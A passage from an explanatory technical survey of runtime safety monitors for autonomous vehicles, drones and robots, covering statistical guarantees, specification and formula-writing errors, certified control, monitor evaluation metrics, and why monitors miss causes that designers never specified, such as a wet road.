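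The paper compares two designs. A "rolling" monitor estimates the current distances and speeds from recent images, subtracts an allowance for error, and combines the results over time. A "semantic" monitor directly estimates scores for whole time windows, such as the smallest distance in the last 16 steps, and subtracts the allowance at the end. The rolling monitor has an easier prediction task, but its allowance must cover the worst error in the whole window.

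The test on real traffic used recorded driving scenarios of about nine seconds from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each converted into a series of small overhead images. Of these scenarios, 50,000 were used for training, 1,066 for setting the error limits and 567 for testing. The monitors' lower limits on the scores were correct more than 90 per cent of the time, as guaranteed. One requirement, about the space in front of the car, was true at every time step in the test. Over windows of 16 steps, the semantic monitor certified it as true 85.5 per cent of the time and the rolling monitor 74.4 per cent.

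The 90 per cent guarantee applied to a randomly chosen moment in each scenario, so it could hold even if the monitor missed many of the violations. Another safety requirement was true at 96 per cent of time steps. The semantic monitor certified 85 per cent of all steps as safe, and 98.5 per cent of these certificates were correct. But it also certified 31.9 per cent of the steps at which the requirement was false. Because such steps were rare, those wrongly certified made up only 1.3 per cent of all steps, well within the 10 per cent allowed.

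Hoxha and colleagues also tested a stronger guarantee, that in 90 per cent of scenarios the limits are correct at every moment. With this guarantee, the semantic monitor made no wrong certifications, but it certified only 52 per cent of steps for the same requirement. For another requirement, which was true at 62 per cent of steps, the share certified fell from 32.6 to 4.3 per cent.

The scenarios used to set the limits and to test them were random samples from the same part of the dataset. This makes exchangeability plausible, but the experiment did not test how the monitor would perform in a new city or in different weather. For such shifts, Hoxha and colleagues refer to the method of Zhao and colleagues, which requires a guess at ε.

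### Stopping a run before it fails

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) uses PAC-Bayes theory to train the monitor instead of the policy. The monitor is a neural network that receives the last four depth images from a drone, 20 times a second, and predicts whether the drone will crash. An alarm makes the drone stop and land. Stopping takes about half a second, so the network has to predict a crash ten images ahead.

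Successive images in a flight depend on each other, so using each image as a data point would violate the theory's assumption of independent data. Farid, Snyder and colleagues therefore count each flight as one data point. The monitor makes an error if it raises an alarm in a flight that would have ended safely, or raises no alarm before a crash. The PAC-Bayes bound then limits the share of new flights in which the monitor makes an error.

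Limiting the total error isn't enough when failures are rare. In the paper's example, 12.5 per cent of runs fail and the observations contain too little information to make any failure more likely than not. The monitor with the smallest total error then never raises an alarm, so it is right 87.5 per cent of the time but misses every failure. The paper therefore derives separate bounds for false and missed alarms and lets engineers choose how much weight to give each during training.

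They tested the drone in two settings, one with randomly placed obstacles and one with extra obstacles hidden behind others. The table gives the share of flights with a false or missed alarm.

| Setting | Guaranteed limit | Simulation | Real drone, 15 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 12.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 13.3% |

All three errors with the real drone were false alarms, and the monitor correctly predicted 11 crashes. In a similar experiment with a robot arm, one of three policies had an error rate of 13.3 per cent in 30 trials, above the bound of 13.0 per cent. The difference is less than one trial, so it is not evidence against the bound.

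Farid, Snyder and colleagues chose PAC-Bayes theory over conformal prediction because a conformal guarantee is an average over possible sets of training data, so an engineer with only one set may end up with a monitor that makes more errors than promised. The PAC-Bayes bound holds for all but a small share, δ, of the possible sets, and engineers can choose δ. However, it needs more data for the same precision.

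The bound on the monitor's errors, like the bound on the arm's failures, applies only while new environments come from the training distribution. In principle, engineers could test it the same way, by counting the monitor's errors in use. But once an alarm has stopped a flight, nobody knows whether the drone would have crashed. In the experiments, the researchers found out by repeating the flight with the monitor switched off.

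## What designers have to supply

The drone's monitor could learn to predict crashes only because its designers had decided what counted as a crash and had recorded flights with and without crashes. Every monitor depends on such decisions. Many of them concern the system's surroundings, so nobody can work them out from the system's program alone.

In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished between three kinds of statement. A requirement describes what should be true in the world, for example that a delivery robot never hits a person. A specification, in their narrow sense of the word, describes what the program must do with the signals it receives and sends. For instance, it must command the brakes when a distance reading falls to 3 m. Domain knowledge consists of facts about the world that are true whatever the program does. With K for the domain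 knowledge, S for the specification and R for the requirement, designers have to show that

K, S ⊢ R

Rushby's theorem for certification has the same form, with his assumptions in the place of K.

Suppose the robot travels at up to 2 m/s. Its designers assume that the sensor never overstates the distance to a person, the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s² or more, and people approach it at less than 2 m/s. If so, the robot stops within 1 second and 1 m, and a person comes less than 2 m closer in that time, so braking at 3 m is enough. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 2 seconds and 2 m, and a person could come almost 4 m closer. The program still meets its specification, but the robot can hit someone. A monitor that only checks whether the program commands the brakes at 3 m would raise no alarm.

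Someone therefore has to state the facts in K. *Certified Control* (Daniel Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety argument as a chain whose links include the software's specification, the physical properties of sensors and surroundings, and assumptions about how people behave. Engineers may be able to prove that the code meets its specification, but they can't prove the physical facts in the same way, so experts have to formulate and justify those by inspection.

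### Inputs for each kind of monitor

The inputs differ with what the monitor checks.

| The monitor checks | Designers supply |
|---|---|
| A written specification | The property as a formula, a measurable quantity for each condition in it, and thresholds such as 3 m |
| The assumptions of a proof | A list of the assumptions, a way to measure each one, and the slack allowed for effects the model neglects |
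| A statistical bound | A cost for each run, calibration data from past runs, and tolerated rates of false and missed alarms |

Even a simple cost function involves a judgement. If a robot arm's cost is 0 whenever it lifts a mug, the monitor will not detect that the arm has started to chip the mugs.

Designers also have to decide what should happen after an alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey and framework for robots that combine learned software with physical action, lists five items to specify for each monitored condition. The second column applies them to the delivery robot's brakes, with invented values.

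| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumption or constraint | The robot can stop within 1 m |
| The signal and its update rate | Wheel slip, ten times a second |
| The threshold or decision rule | More than 10 per cent slip in three successive readings |
| The response and its deadline | Halve the speed within half a second |
| The authority that confirms or resolves the event | The site supervisor, who checks the floor before the robot returns to full speed |

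On the wet floor with half the usual braking, this response works. At 1 m/s the robot stops within half a metre, in 1 second, and a person comes less than 2 m closer. If only a quarter of the usual braking is left, the robot still stops within 1 m at the lower speed, so the monitored assumption is true again. But stopping now takes 2 seconds, and a person could come almost 4 m closer. The designers chose the wrong condition to monitor, because safety also depends on how long the robot takes to stop.

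Stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing or supporting a person. It also warns that people react too slowly to prevent many collisions, and that an emergency button offers little protection if the operator lacks the information, training or time to use it. Designers also have to specify what happens when a monitor fails, for example because its data is stale or operators receive too many alerts.

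### Which assumptions researchers state

The survey by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how much of this can be found in published research. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance). They tagged each assumption by subject, some with several tags, for a total of 637 tags.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags |
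|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other vehicles, people and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, starting conditions and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety guarantees were the most common kind, but they relied on a smaller share of assumptions about perception than guarantees about performance or about whether a workable plan exists. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. They cite an exception, a proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay that is valid only if at most k of any m consecutive readings are missing. A monitor can check that condition by counting missing readings, which would not be possible if the proof assumed only that the sensors work.

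These figures describe research papers, so they don't show what companies do. Li and colleagues selected papers with explicit guarantees, and they think their sample probably contains too much modelling and too little perception and deployment. Authors may also have left out assumptions to save space, and manufacturers may record their sensing assumptions in unpublished documents. Some of the gap may come from the tagging, since the broad tag for abstraction may include some assumptions about sensing. Counting the assumptions in a paper also doesn't show how many are missing.

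### How well people write and check formulas

Designers who know what they want to require still have to write it correctly. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to linear temporal logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The study began with 90 students writing and answering questions about the logic, and three later rounds used the most revealing of those questions. Participants translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The researchers who took part had all used or studied the logic, and 22 of the 29 worked at least partly on formal methods, the field that includes model checking and theorem proving.

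| Participants | Wrong answers when writing formulas | Wrong answers when reading them |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing specifications was to leave out an "always". Suppose a designer wants the delivery robot to return to its dock whenever its battery is low. The correct formula is G (low → returning), where G means "always", but the designer writes only low → returning. The shorter formula applies only to the first moment of the run. If the robot sets out with a full battery, a monitor outputs "true" at once and never checks the battery again.

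When reading, many participants also thought that "p until q" could be true even if q never happened. Some wrong answers came from ambiguity in the English. In the first round of the table, 18 formulas correctly expressed a reading of the sentence other than the intended one. For example, "The blue light will turn on" might mean that the light is on at some point, or that it is off now and comes on later.

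A second person might catch such mistakes by checking the formula. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this with signal temporal logic. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations in a simple game of capture the flag, together with a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, whether some such plans could lose, or whether no plan could obey it at all. They earned money for each correct answer.

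Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering all the plans the specification permitted. In a safety review, this is the worse kind of error because the reviewer approves a specification that has a gap.

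Writing the specifications in English or as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues caution against applying their figures directly to real robots, since the game was new to everyone and a mistake cost only a small payment. But of 25 papers that claimed or assumed that people can interpret formal specifications, they found none that had tested this on anyone but its authors.

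### Translating from English

Engineers normally translate requirements into formulas by hand. Language models can help, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that people still have to supervise them closely. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to identify which translations to trust.

GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones, got 48 per cent of formulas wrong after seeing twenty examples. A smaller model trained specifically to translate into a logic for spatial tasks got about 15 per cent wrong, and another specialised model got about 2 per cent wrong. The three models did not all translate the same material, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

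The method scores each translation of an English instruction into a logical formula in two ways. First, one language model turns the formula back into English, and another judges whether the result matches the original instruction. Second, the translator produces five formulas for the same instruction, and a program checks how many are logically equivalent. Agreement alone isn't enough, because 37.5 per cent of the consistent translations into signal temporal logic were still wrong. The method averages the two scores and withholds the formula if the average is too low.

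A conformal method sets the threshold, using translations whose correctness is known for calibration. Designers supply a risk budget, such as 10 per cent, which limits the share of all instructions that lead to an accepted but wrong formula. The share of accepted formulas that are wrong can be higher. With a 10 per cent budget, the method accepted 34.7 per cent of GPT-5.2's translations into signal temporal logic. If errors used the whole budget, 10 of every 34.7 accepted formulas, or about 29 per cent, would be wrong. The method accepted 88.9 per cent of the trained spatial model's translations, and the same calculation gives about 11 per cent. For linear temporal logic, GPT-5.2 made so many mistakes that the method accepted nothing at this budget.

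Part of the difficulty is that instructions can be ambiguous or incomplete. In the test material, 114 sentences appeared with conflicting reference formulas, so no method could tell from the sentence alone which formula its author meant. Even a perfect translation of "brake when someone is 3 m away" would not account for wet floors.

### Defining a condition with pictures

Some conditions, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding an object, are easy to recognise but hard to express as a measurement. Designers normally have to build a detector for each one. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets designers supply example images instead.

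An encoder, a neural network trained in advance, converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images of similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. During a run, the monitor measures the distance from the current image's embedding to that of the closest example. The condition counts as true while this distance is at or below a threshold. Designers can combine such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until" as usual.

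In one example, the pictures show an object that the gripper is not holding, and the specification requires that the object stay ungrasped. The threshold is 0.409, and four successive distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last one exceeds the threshold, so the monitor reports a violation, and by then the gripper has grasped the object.

Kapoor and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and equals 1 for a perfect monitor. Their method averaged 0.82 in three simulated settings with robot arms, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for two earlier methods based on embeddings. It scored only 0.59 on the hardest task, sorting coloured blocks. It averaged 0.81 on recordings of real robots, but these covered only five episodes.

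Designers no longer need a separate detector, but they have to choose the images, the encoder and the way to measure distance, and they need labelled runs to set the threshold. For a simulated car, one threshold detected 83 per cent of the moments when the car was at its goal, and 87 per cent of its detections were correct. A more cautious threshold, set by conformal prediction, detected 93 per cent of those moments, but only 79 per cent of its detections were correct. The images also leave the condition partly undefined, because people can't yet tell which features of an image most affect the encoder's output. The method works poorly when the encoder gives similar embeddings to situations that the designers need to distinguish.

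### Why a car's monitor has to give something up

Setting any threshold means choosing between false and missed alarms. Jackson and colleagues argue that designers of self-driving cars face a harder choice, because a conventional monitor, which interprets the sensor data itself, can't be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. A verifiable monitor is simple enough for engineers to prove it correct. A tolerant one intervenes only when the car's planned action is dangerous. A sensitive one prevents accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

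Snow is the main example. A lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect them too. A simple monitor might brake whenever more than 10 per cent of the reflections come from nearby, but it would miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10 per cent of the view. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle but also make the car brake for snow. To get both cases right, the monitor needs software that distinguishes snowflakes from solid objects, and that software is difficult to verify.

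Existing systems fit this pattern. Automatic emergency braking, which many cars have, may act too late to avoid a crash. Other safety systems use the car's full perception software, so they can recognise dangers well but are unlikely to be verifiable. The argument rests on such examples and is not a proof. It also applies only to monitors that have to recognise obstacles. A monitor that compares speed with a limit needs only a speedometer, and could have all three properties for that narrow task.

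The proposed way out is to make the main controller provide evidence. Before driving on, it selects lidar readings that show a clear path and sends them to the monitor as a certificate. The sensor signs its readings digitally, so the controller can leave some out but can't invent any. The monitor then checks three things:

- Every point in the certificate is at least the car's stopping distance away.
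- The points reach across the whole lane and from the bottom to the top of the area the car needs.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

If all three are true, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The controller can use any method to remove the snow. If it also removes a real obstacle, the certificate has a gap and the monitor rejects it.

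Jackson and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for a model car at one-tenth scale. The monitor has 32 lines of code, which they proved correct by hand, and the controller has 2,162. When they dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, the monitor accepted the certificate if the path was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. They report these tests as demonstrations and give no error rates.

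The design relies on the controller to assemble evidence that the road is clear. If the controller does this badly on an empty road, the car stops unnecessarily, so the monitor's tolerance depends on software that nobody has verified. The guarantee also depends on the lidar and the brakes working as assumed. Designers also have to choose how large a gap to permit between lidar points. A tall, very thin pole could fit between the points, and a paper bag leaves the same hole in the certificate as a rock of the same size.

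### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

To compare such designs, engineers need to know how much safer a monitor makes the system and how much useful work it prevents. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures, each an average over many situations:

- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
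- Residual hazard is the safety score with perfect perception minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the system's hazard without the monitor. To calculate these quantities, designers have to supply test data labeled with the correct answers, along with two scoring rules, one for safety and one for progress on the mission.

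The scoring rules can change the result completely. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. Its monitor stopped the car if the camera image had too little contrast or objects appeared implausibly from one image to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with various image faults and scored the same monitor in two ways.

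| Scoring rule | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time over the whole run | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little loss under the first rule. Under the second, it prevents half the accidents but reduces driving time by 80 percentage points. This reduction is large mainly because an alarm ends the run, so one early false alarm counts as a single error under the first rule and as a lost journey under the second. There were few accidents, about eight without the monitor and four with it.

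A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and its monitor could reject sites that looked dangerous. Guerin and colleagues found a safety gain of 0.805 when they scored each candidate site separately, but 0.108 when they scored the site where the drone would land, because rejecting a good site sometimes left only worse ones.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the three measures to monitors that use conditions such as weather and image quality to predict when a car's object detector will miss something. Their own monitor uses human-readable if-then rules. The table compares it with a neural network and with random alarms on hazardous misses, those that could lead to a collision with a stopped car.

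| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 |

According to the paper's abstract, the readable rules increase safety more than other monitors do, but in this test they caught no hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain, because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, and hazardous misses occurred in only about one image in 200. The neural network caught most of them, but it raised roughly 160 needless alarms for each one. Designers have to decide whether catching these misses is worth that many needless alarms.

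## Why a monitor cannot see a cause that the specification never mentions

Changing a monitor's threshold can help only if dangerous situations produce different readings from safe ones. Sometimes they don't, because the failure comes from something the designers never wrote down and the monitor doesn't measure.

### The invented car on a wet road

The invented car's guarantee covers speeds up to 20 m/s and obstacles first detected at least 35 m away, and its monitor checks both conditions. Suppose the designers measured the braking rate of 8 m/s² on a dry track and left the road surface out of the specification.

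Rain then halves the car's deceleration to 4 m/s². The car still covers 10 m in the half second before its brakes act, then takes another 400/8 = 50 m to stop, for a total of 60 m. The table compares the two roads when an obstacle appears 40 m ahead.

| Moment | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the obstacle at 20 m/s | Both conditions are true | Both conditions are true |
| The brakes act with 30 m left | The car needs 25 m | The car needs 50 m |
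| Outcome | It stops 5 m short | It hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s |

The impact speed is √(400 − 2 × 4 × 30) = √160. The monitor raises no alarm on either road, which is correct for the conditions it checks.

A monitor that also measured deceleration would detect the problem as soon as the brakes acted. By then the car would have 30 m left and need 50 m, and it would already be braking as hard as it could. With a grip measurement beforehand, the car could have kept to 16 m/s, from which it can stop in 16/2 + 16²/8 = 40 m. Unless it can steer round the obstacle, the car has to slow down before the obstacle appears to avoid a collision.

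### The argument and its premises

The example follows a general argument with three premises:

1. A monitor's verdict depends only on what it observes.
2. Two environments can produce the same observations until it is too late to act.
3. The guarantee holds in one of these environments and fails in the other.

If all three are true, the monitor gives the same verdict in both environments while there is still time to act. Raising an alarm would be a mistake on the dry road, and not raising one would miss the failure on the wet road. Deciding at random would only trade one error for the other. A monitor that raised an alarm with probability one half would give a false alarm in half the dry runs and miss half the failures on wet roads.

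Better calculation cannot overcome the first premise. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* points out that even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk because it cannot observe the system's actual path.

The second premise depends partly on the specification. Engineers who never think about grip have no reason to install a sensor for it. Even if the car's camera records a wet road, the monitor doesn't use the image, because its two conditions include only speed and distance. Engineers could fix that by adding a rule, but a cause that leaves no trace in the car's recordings would require a new sensor. Either way, they first have to realise that grip matters.

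Bollig gives an exact version of the argument for hidden faults, a subject that goes back to work by Sampath and colleagues in 1995. Suppose engineers want a monitor that never raises a false alarm and reports every fault within D steps. Such a monitor exists unless the model of the system contains a pair of runs with these properties:

- One run has a fault at some step k.
- The other has no fault up to step k + D.
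- The observations in both runs are the same up to step k + D.

A hidden fault can still be detectable. In one of Bollig's examples, a fault always leads to an abnormal reading two steps later, so the monitor can infer it. In another, the readings stay normal forever and no monitor can detect the fault. In an intermediate case, an abnormal reading always comes eventually but may take any length of time, so a monitor will detect every fault but can't guarantee to do so by any fixed deadline. A car that can measure its grip only during a hard stop has a similar problem, because the next hard stop may be a long time away.

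A program can efficiently search a model with a finite number of states for such pairs of runs, but it can only find faults that the model contains. If the designers leave wet roads out of the model, the search won't find the pair in which the car brakes for the same obstacle on a dry road and on a wet one.

### When the observations differ slightly

Observations in two environments are rarely identical. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, again the largest gap in the probability of any one event. For any monitor,

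false-alarm rate + missed-alarm rate ≥ 1 − δ

To prove this, let m be the missed-alarm rate. The monitor then raises an alarm in a fraction 1 − m of dangerous runs. Whether it raises an alarm depends on the observations, so the probability of an alarm can be at most δ lower in the safe environment. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least 1 − m − δ, and the two error rates add up to at least 1 − δ.

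If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8. Suppose the car's lidar picks up stray reflections in 30 per cent of wet runs and 10 per cent of dry ones, and nothing else differs before the brakes act. A monitor that raises an alarm at every stray reflection has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and a missed-alarm rate of 70 per cent. No monitor using these observations can achieve a smaller sum. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting a classifier's mistakes, includes a proof that the best detector's error rates add up to exactly 1 − δ, where δ is the distance. Both rates can be zero only if the two sets of observations essentially never overlap, as the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explain.

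The bound applies only to the sum of the two error rates. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) notes that an argument from total variation can't separate the roles of the two errors, which matters when a missed alarm is much worse than a false one. If the designers accept a missed-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the bound shows that at least 79 per cent of dry runs will have a false alarm. With the stray reflections, the monitor would have to raise an alarm in nearly all the runs without reflections too, and about 99 per cent of dry runs would have a false alarm.

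Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove the bound for a gate that approves or refuses a controller's proposed actions. The two errors are approving an unsafe action and refusing a safe one. The gate may run its own tests, such as touching the brakes, but repeating them doesn't help if no available test gives different results in the two environments. If the results differ slightly, more tests can help, but slowly. For a standard model with random noise, the limit on the distance grows with the square root of the number of tests, so doubling the limit takes four times as many tests.

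### Whether the car could measure its grip

Gentle braking would not reveal which road the invented car is on. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it slows at that rate on both roads, because both provide enough grip. Real tyres behave similarly. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) reports that friction is only weakly observable until a tyre reaches its peak force. The relation between force and slip under gentle braking varies with the surface, but estimates of it tend to be noisy.

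*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) divides friction estimation into cause-based methods, which measure properties of the road or tyre that are related to friction, and effect-based methods, which measure how the vehicle responds. Effect-based methods are generally more accurate and repeatable. However, a vehicle can't respond to a surface until it reaches it, as *Estimating friction coefficient using generative modelling* (2023) points out. The invented car needs a warning at least 19 m before a wet stretch to slow to 16 m/s in time, because it covers 10 m before its brakes act and another 9 m while it slows on the dry road.

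That warning has been difficult to get. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) reports that special road sensors were too expensive for production vehicles and that cameras had limited accuracy in changing light. It also describes a commercial service from NIRA Dynamics that collects data from cars while they brake or accelerate and combines it on a server. In principle, a car that has crossed a wet stretch could warn the next one. The second premise can therefore become false as sensors and shared data improve, but only for causes that somebody has thought of measuring.

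### Monitors that need no list of causes

Several kinds of monitor can respond to causes that nobody named, so they seem to escape the argument. Each does so under certain conditions.

An outcome monitor that counts failures can expose any cause that makes them more frequent, but only if the system can tolerate the failures, as with the robot arm that dropped bowls. In software, a failure may be harmless because the program can suspend its work and handle the error. Mitsch and Platzer consider this approach fundamentally flawed for physical systems, since a collision cannot be undone. An outcome monitor could try to predict the collision instead, but it would need a braking rate. If it uses 8 m/s², it will predict that the car on the wet road stops with 5 m to spare.

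A model monitor such as ModelPlex can detect reduced braking without any rule about rain, and it would respond in the same way to oil or worn tyres. Mitsch and Platzer give wheel slip as an example of such a disturbance, and note that the car can estimate its effect only afterwards, from the change in speed. That is early enough if the car has plenty of room for its first hard stop. If the first obstacle is 80 m away and the car stops after 60 m, it can use the measured braking rate of 4 m/s² to limit its speed for the rest of the journey. If the first obstacle is 40 m away, the measurement comes too late to prevent a collision. A model monitor can also miss the true cause if a different one explains the readings, as with the heater and the draught.

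Monitors that compare each reading only with the previous one can also miss gradual changes. In an example by Mitsch and Platzer, an aircraft's monitor assumes that another aircraft flies at a constant speed, which its sensor measures to within 0.1. Two correct readings can differ by 0.2, so the monitor has to accept a change of that size at every step. Starting from 0.5, the true speed could drift by as much as 2 over nine steps without an alarm. A safety margin wide enough for the whole drift would restrict the aircraft's movement. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also derive a monitor that keeps a running estimate from all the readings and can detect the drift. Their proof assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit.

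A novelty detector learns what ordinary inputs look like and raises an alarm at unfamiliar ones, so designers don't have to list the causes. It helps when the cause changes the inputs before the danger arises, as when standing water makes the road look unfamiliar to the camera. It cannot detect causes that leave its inputs unchanged, like the wind that didn't show up in the drone's depth images. It can also miss a plainly visible cause. If the designers trained the detector on images from all kinds of weather but measured the brakes only on a dry track, rain will look familiar and raise no alarm. False alarms are a problem too, because the car has to slow down or stop whenever something is unfamiliar but harmless.

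Finally, designers can use a wide safety margin. If they assume braking of only 4 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop within 35 m falls from 20 m/s to just under 15 m/s. This gets round the argument because the lower speed is safe on both wet and dry roads, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish them and the car needs no rain sensor. The margin also covers worn tyres or oil, as long as the brakes still achieve 4 m/s². But the car has to drive more slowly on dry roads as well. Better observation would let it drive faster when that is safe, so Wan and colleagues describe observation quality as determining how much a system gives up by being cautious.

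The margin also has a limit. On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², a car travelling at just under 15 m/s needs about 118 m to stop. To cover ice as well, the designers would have to keep the car below 8 m/s at all times. A braking margin also does not protect against other kinds of causes, such as an obstacle that starts to move towards the car.

Wan and colleagues describe two other ways to stay safe without distinguishing the environments. Designers can exclude the dangerous one in advance, for instance by using the car only in a covered, dry depot, or they can switch to a fallback they have separately proved safe. Like a wide margin, these measures work only if the designers' calculations allow for the dangerous environment, at least through a limit such as the lowest possible braking rate. If the calculations include only dry roads, 20 m/s will appear safe in every environment they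 cover.

### Detecting a violation and preventing harm

A journey without alarms does not show that an assumption was true unless engineers have established that the monitor would detect every violation of it. Gopinath (2026) makes this argument in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, a proposal for checking proofs about AI systems while they run, and recommends three verdicts for each condition: established, violated and unknown. The verdict is "unknown" when evidence is missing, outdated or ambiguous.

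With accurate sensors, the monitor in the invented car could output "established" for the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. It should output "unknown" for grip, which could lead the car to slow down. But it outputs no verdict for grip, because the designers never listed grip as a condition.

Even a correct verdict of "established" applies only to the moment of measurement. If the car measures its grip once a second at 20 m/s, it travels 20 m between measurements and could drive well onto a patch of ice in that distance. Gopinath therefore treats detection and prevention as separate obligations. To prevent harm, engineers also need an argument about the time between checks, such as a limit on how quickly the condition can change. If an assumption can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action, periodic checks can't ensure that the failure is caught in time.

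*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires that detection and response together finish before a detected hazard becomes unrecoverable. On the wet road, the deceleration monitor would miss this deadline even if it worked instantly, because the collision is already unavoidable when the brakes first act.

### Other reasons for a missed failure

A monitor can fail to prevent the same collision for reasons other than an unstated assumption, and each reason calls for a different repair.

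| Reason | How it could happen on the wet road | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated assumption | Nobody considered grip | Add grip to the specification and find a way to measure or limit its effect |
| Stated assumption without a monitor | The safety argument requires a dry road, but no program checks for one | Add a check, or keep the car off wet roads |
| Wrong threshold | The monitor estimates that the road allows 4 m/s², but raises an alarm only below 3 m/s² | Correct the threshold |
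| Shared sensor | The wheels lock and the wheel sensor reads zero, so both the controller and the monitor treat the sliding car as stationary | Give the monitor a different way to measure speed |
| Fallback with the same assumption | The alarm comes in time, but emergency braking starts at a distance calculated for 8 m/s² | Choose a fallback that works with less grip |

Investigators can separate some of these cases by reading the safety argument, which contains any stated assumptions, and the car's log. If the threshold was wrong, the log contains a low-grip reading but no alarm, and if the fallback was unsuitable, it contains an alarm. The log may look normal both when an assumption was unstated and when a shared sensor failed. To tell those two cases apart, investigators need independent evidence, such as skid marks that contradict the recorded speed.

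Adding a second sensor doesn't always make a monitor independent. If all the wheels lock, a sensor on another wheel will also read zero. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicate components may depend on the same software, communication, calibration or power supply. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, give the example of a software stop command that waits in the same blocked message queue as other commands. The stop command can't serve as an independent safeguard, because the fault that makes it necessary also delays it.

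A monitor can also approve an unsafe action because the controller keeps submitting proposals. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that wrongly approves any given unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. The risk of an error grows with each new unsafe proposal, as it does with repeated statistical tests. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 40 per cent within 10 attempts and 92 per cent within 50. Wan and colleagues recommend that the gate calculate a set of permitted actions before it receives any proposals, with a limit on the probability that the set contains even one unsafe action. That limit holds however many proposals the controller submits.

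A fallback needs its own safety argument. Gopinath's rule is that the fallback's guarantee can't simply rely on the assumption whose failure triggered the fallback. Emergency braking breaks this rule on the wet road if its guarantee assumes 8 m/s². Slowing to 16 m/s at 2 m/s² would work on both roads, because it needs only a quarter of the dry-road braking. But it takes 2 seconds and 36 m, on top of the half second before the brakes act, so the monitor has to raise the alarm well before the vehicle reaches the obstacle.

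## Accidents and incidents caused by unstated or unchecked assumptions

In several accidents and incidents, including one on a wet runway, a check worked as its designers intended, but an assumption behind it was false.

### A landing that the sensors did not register

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

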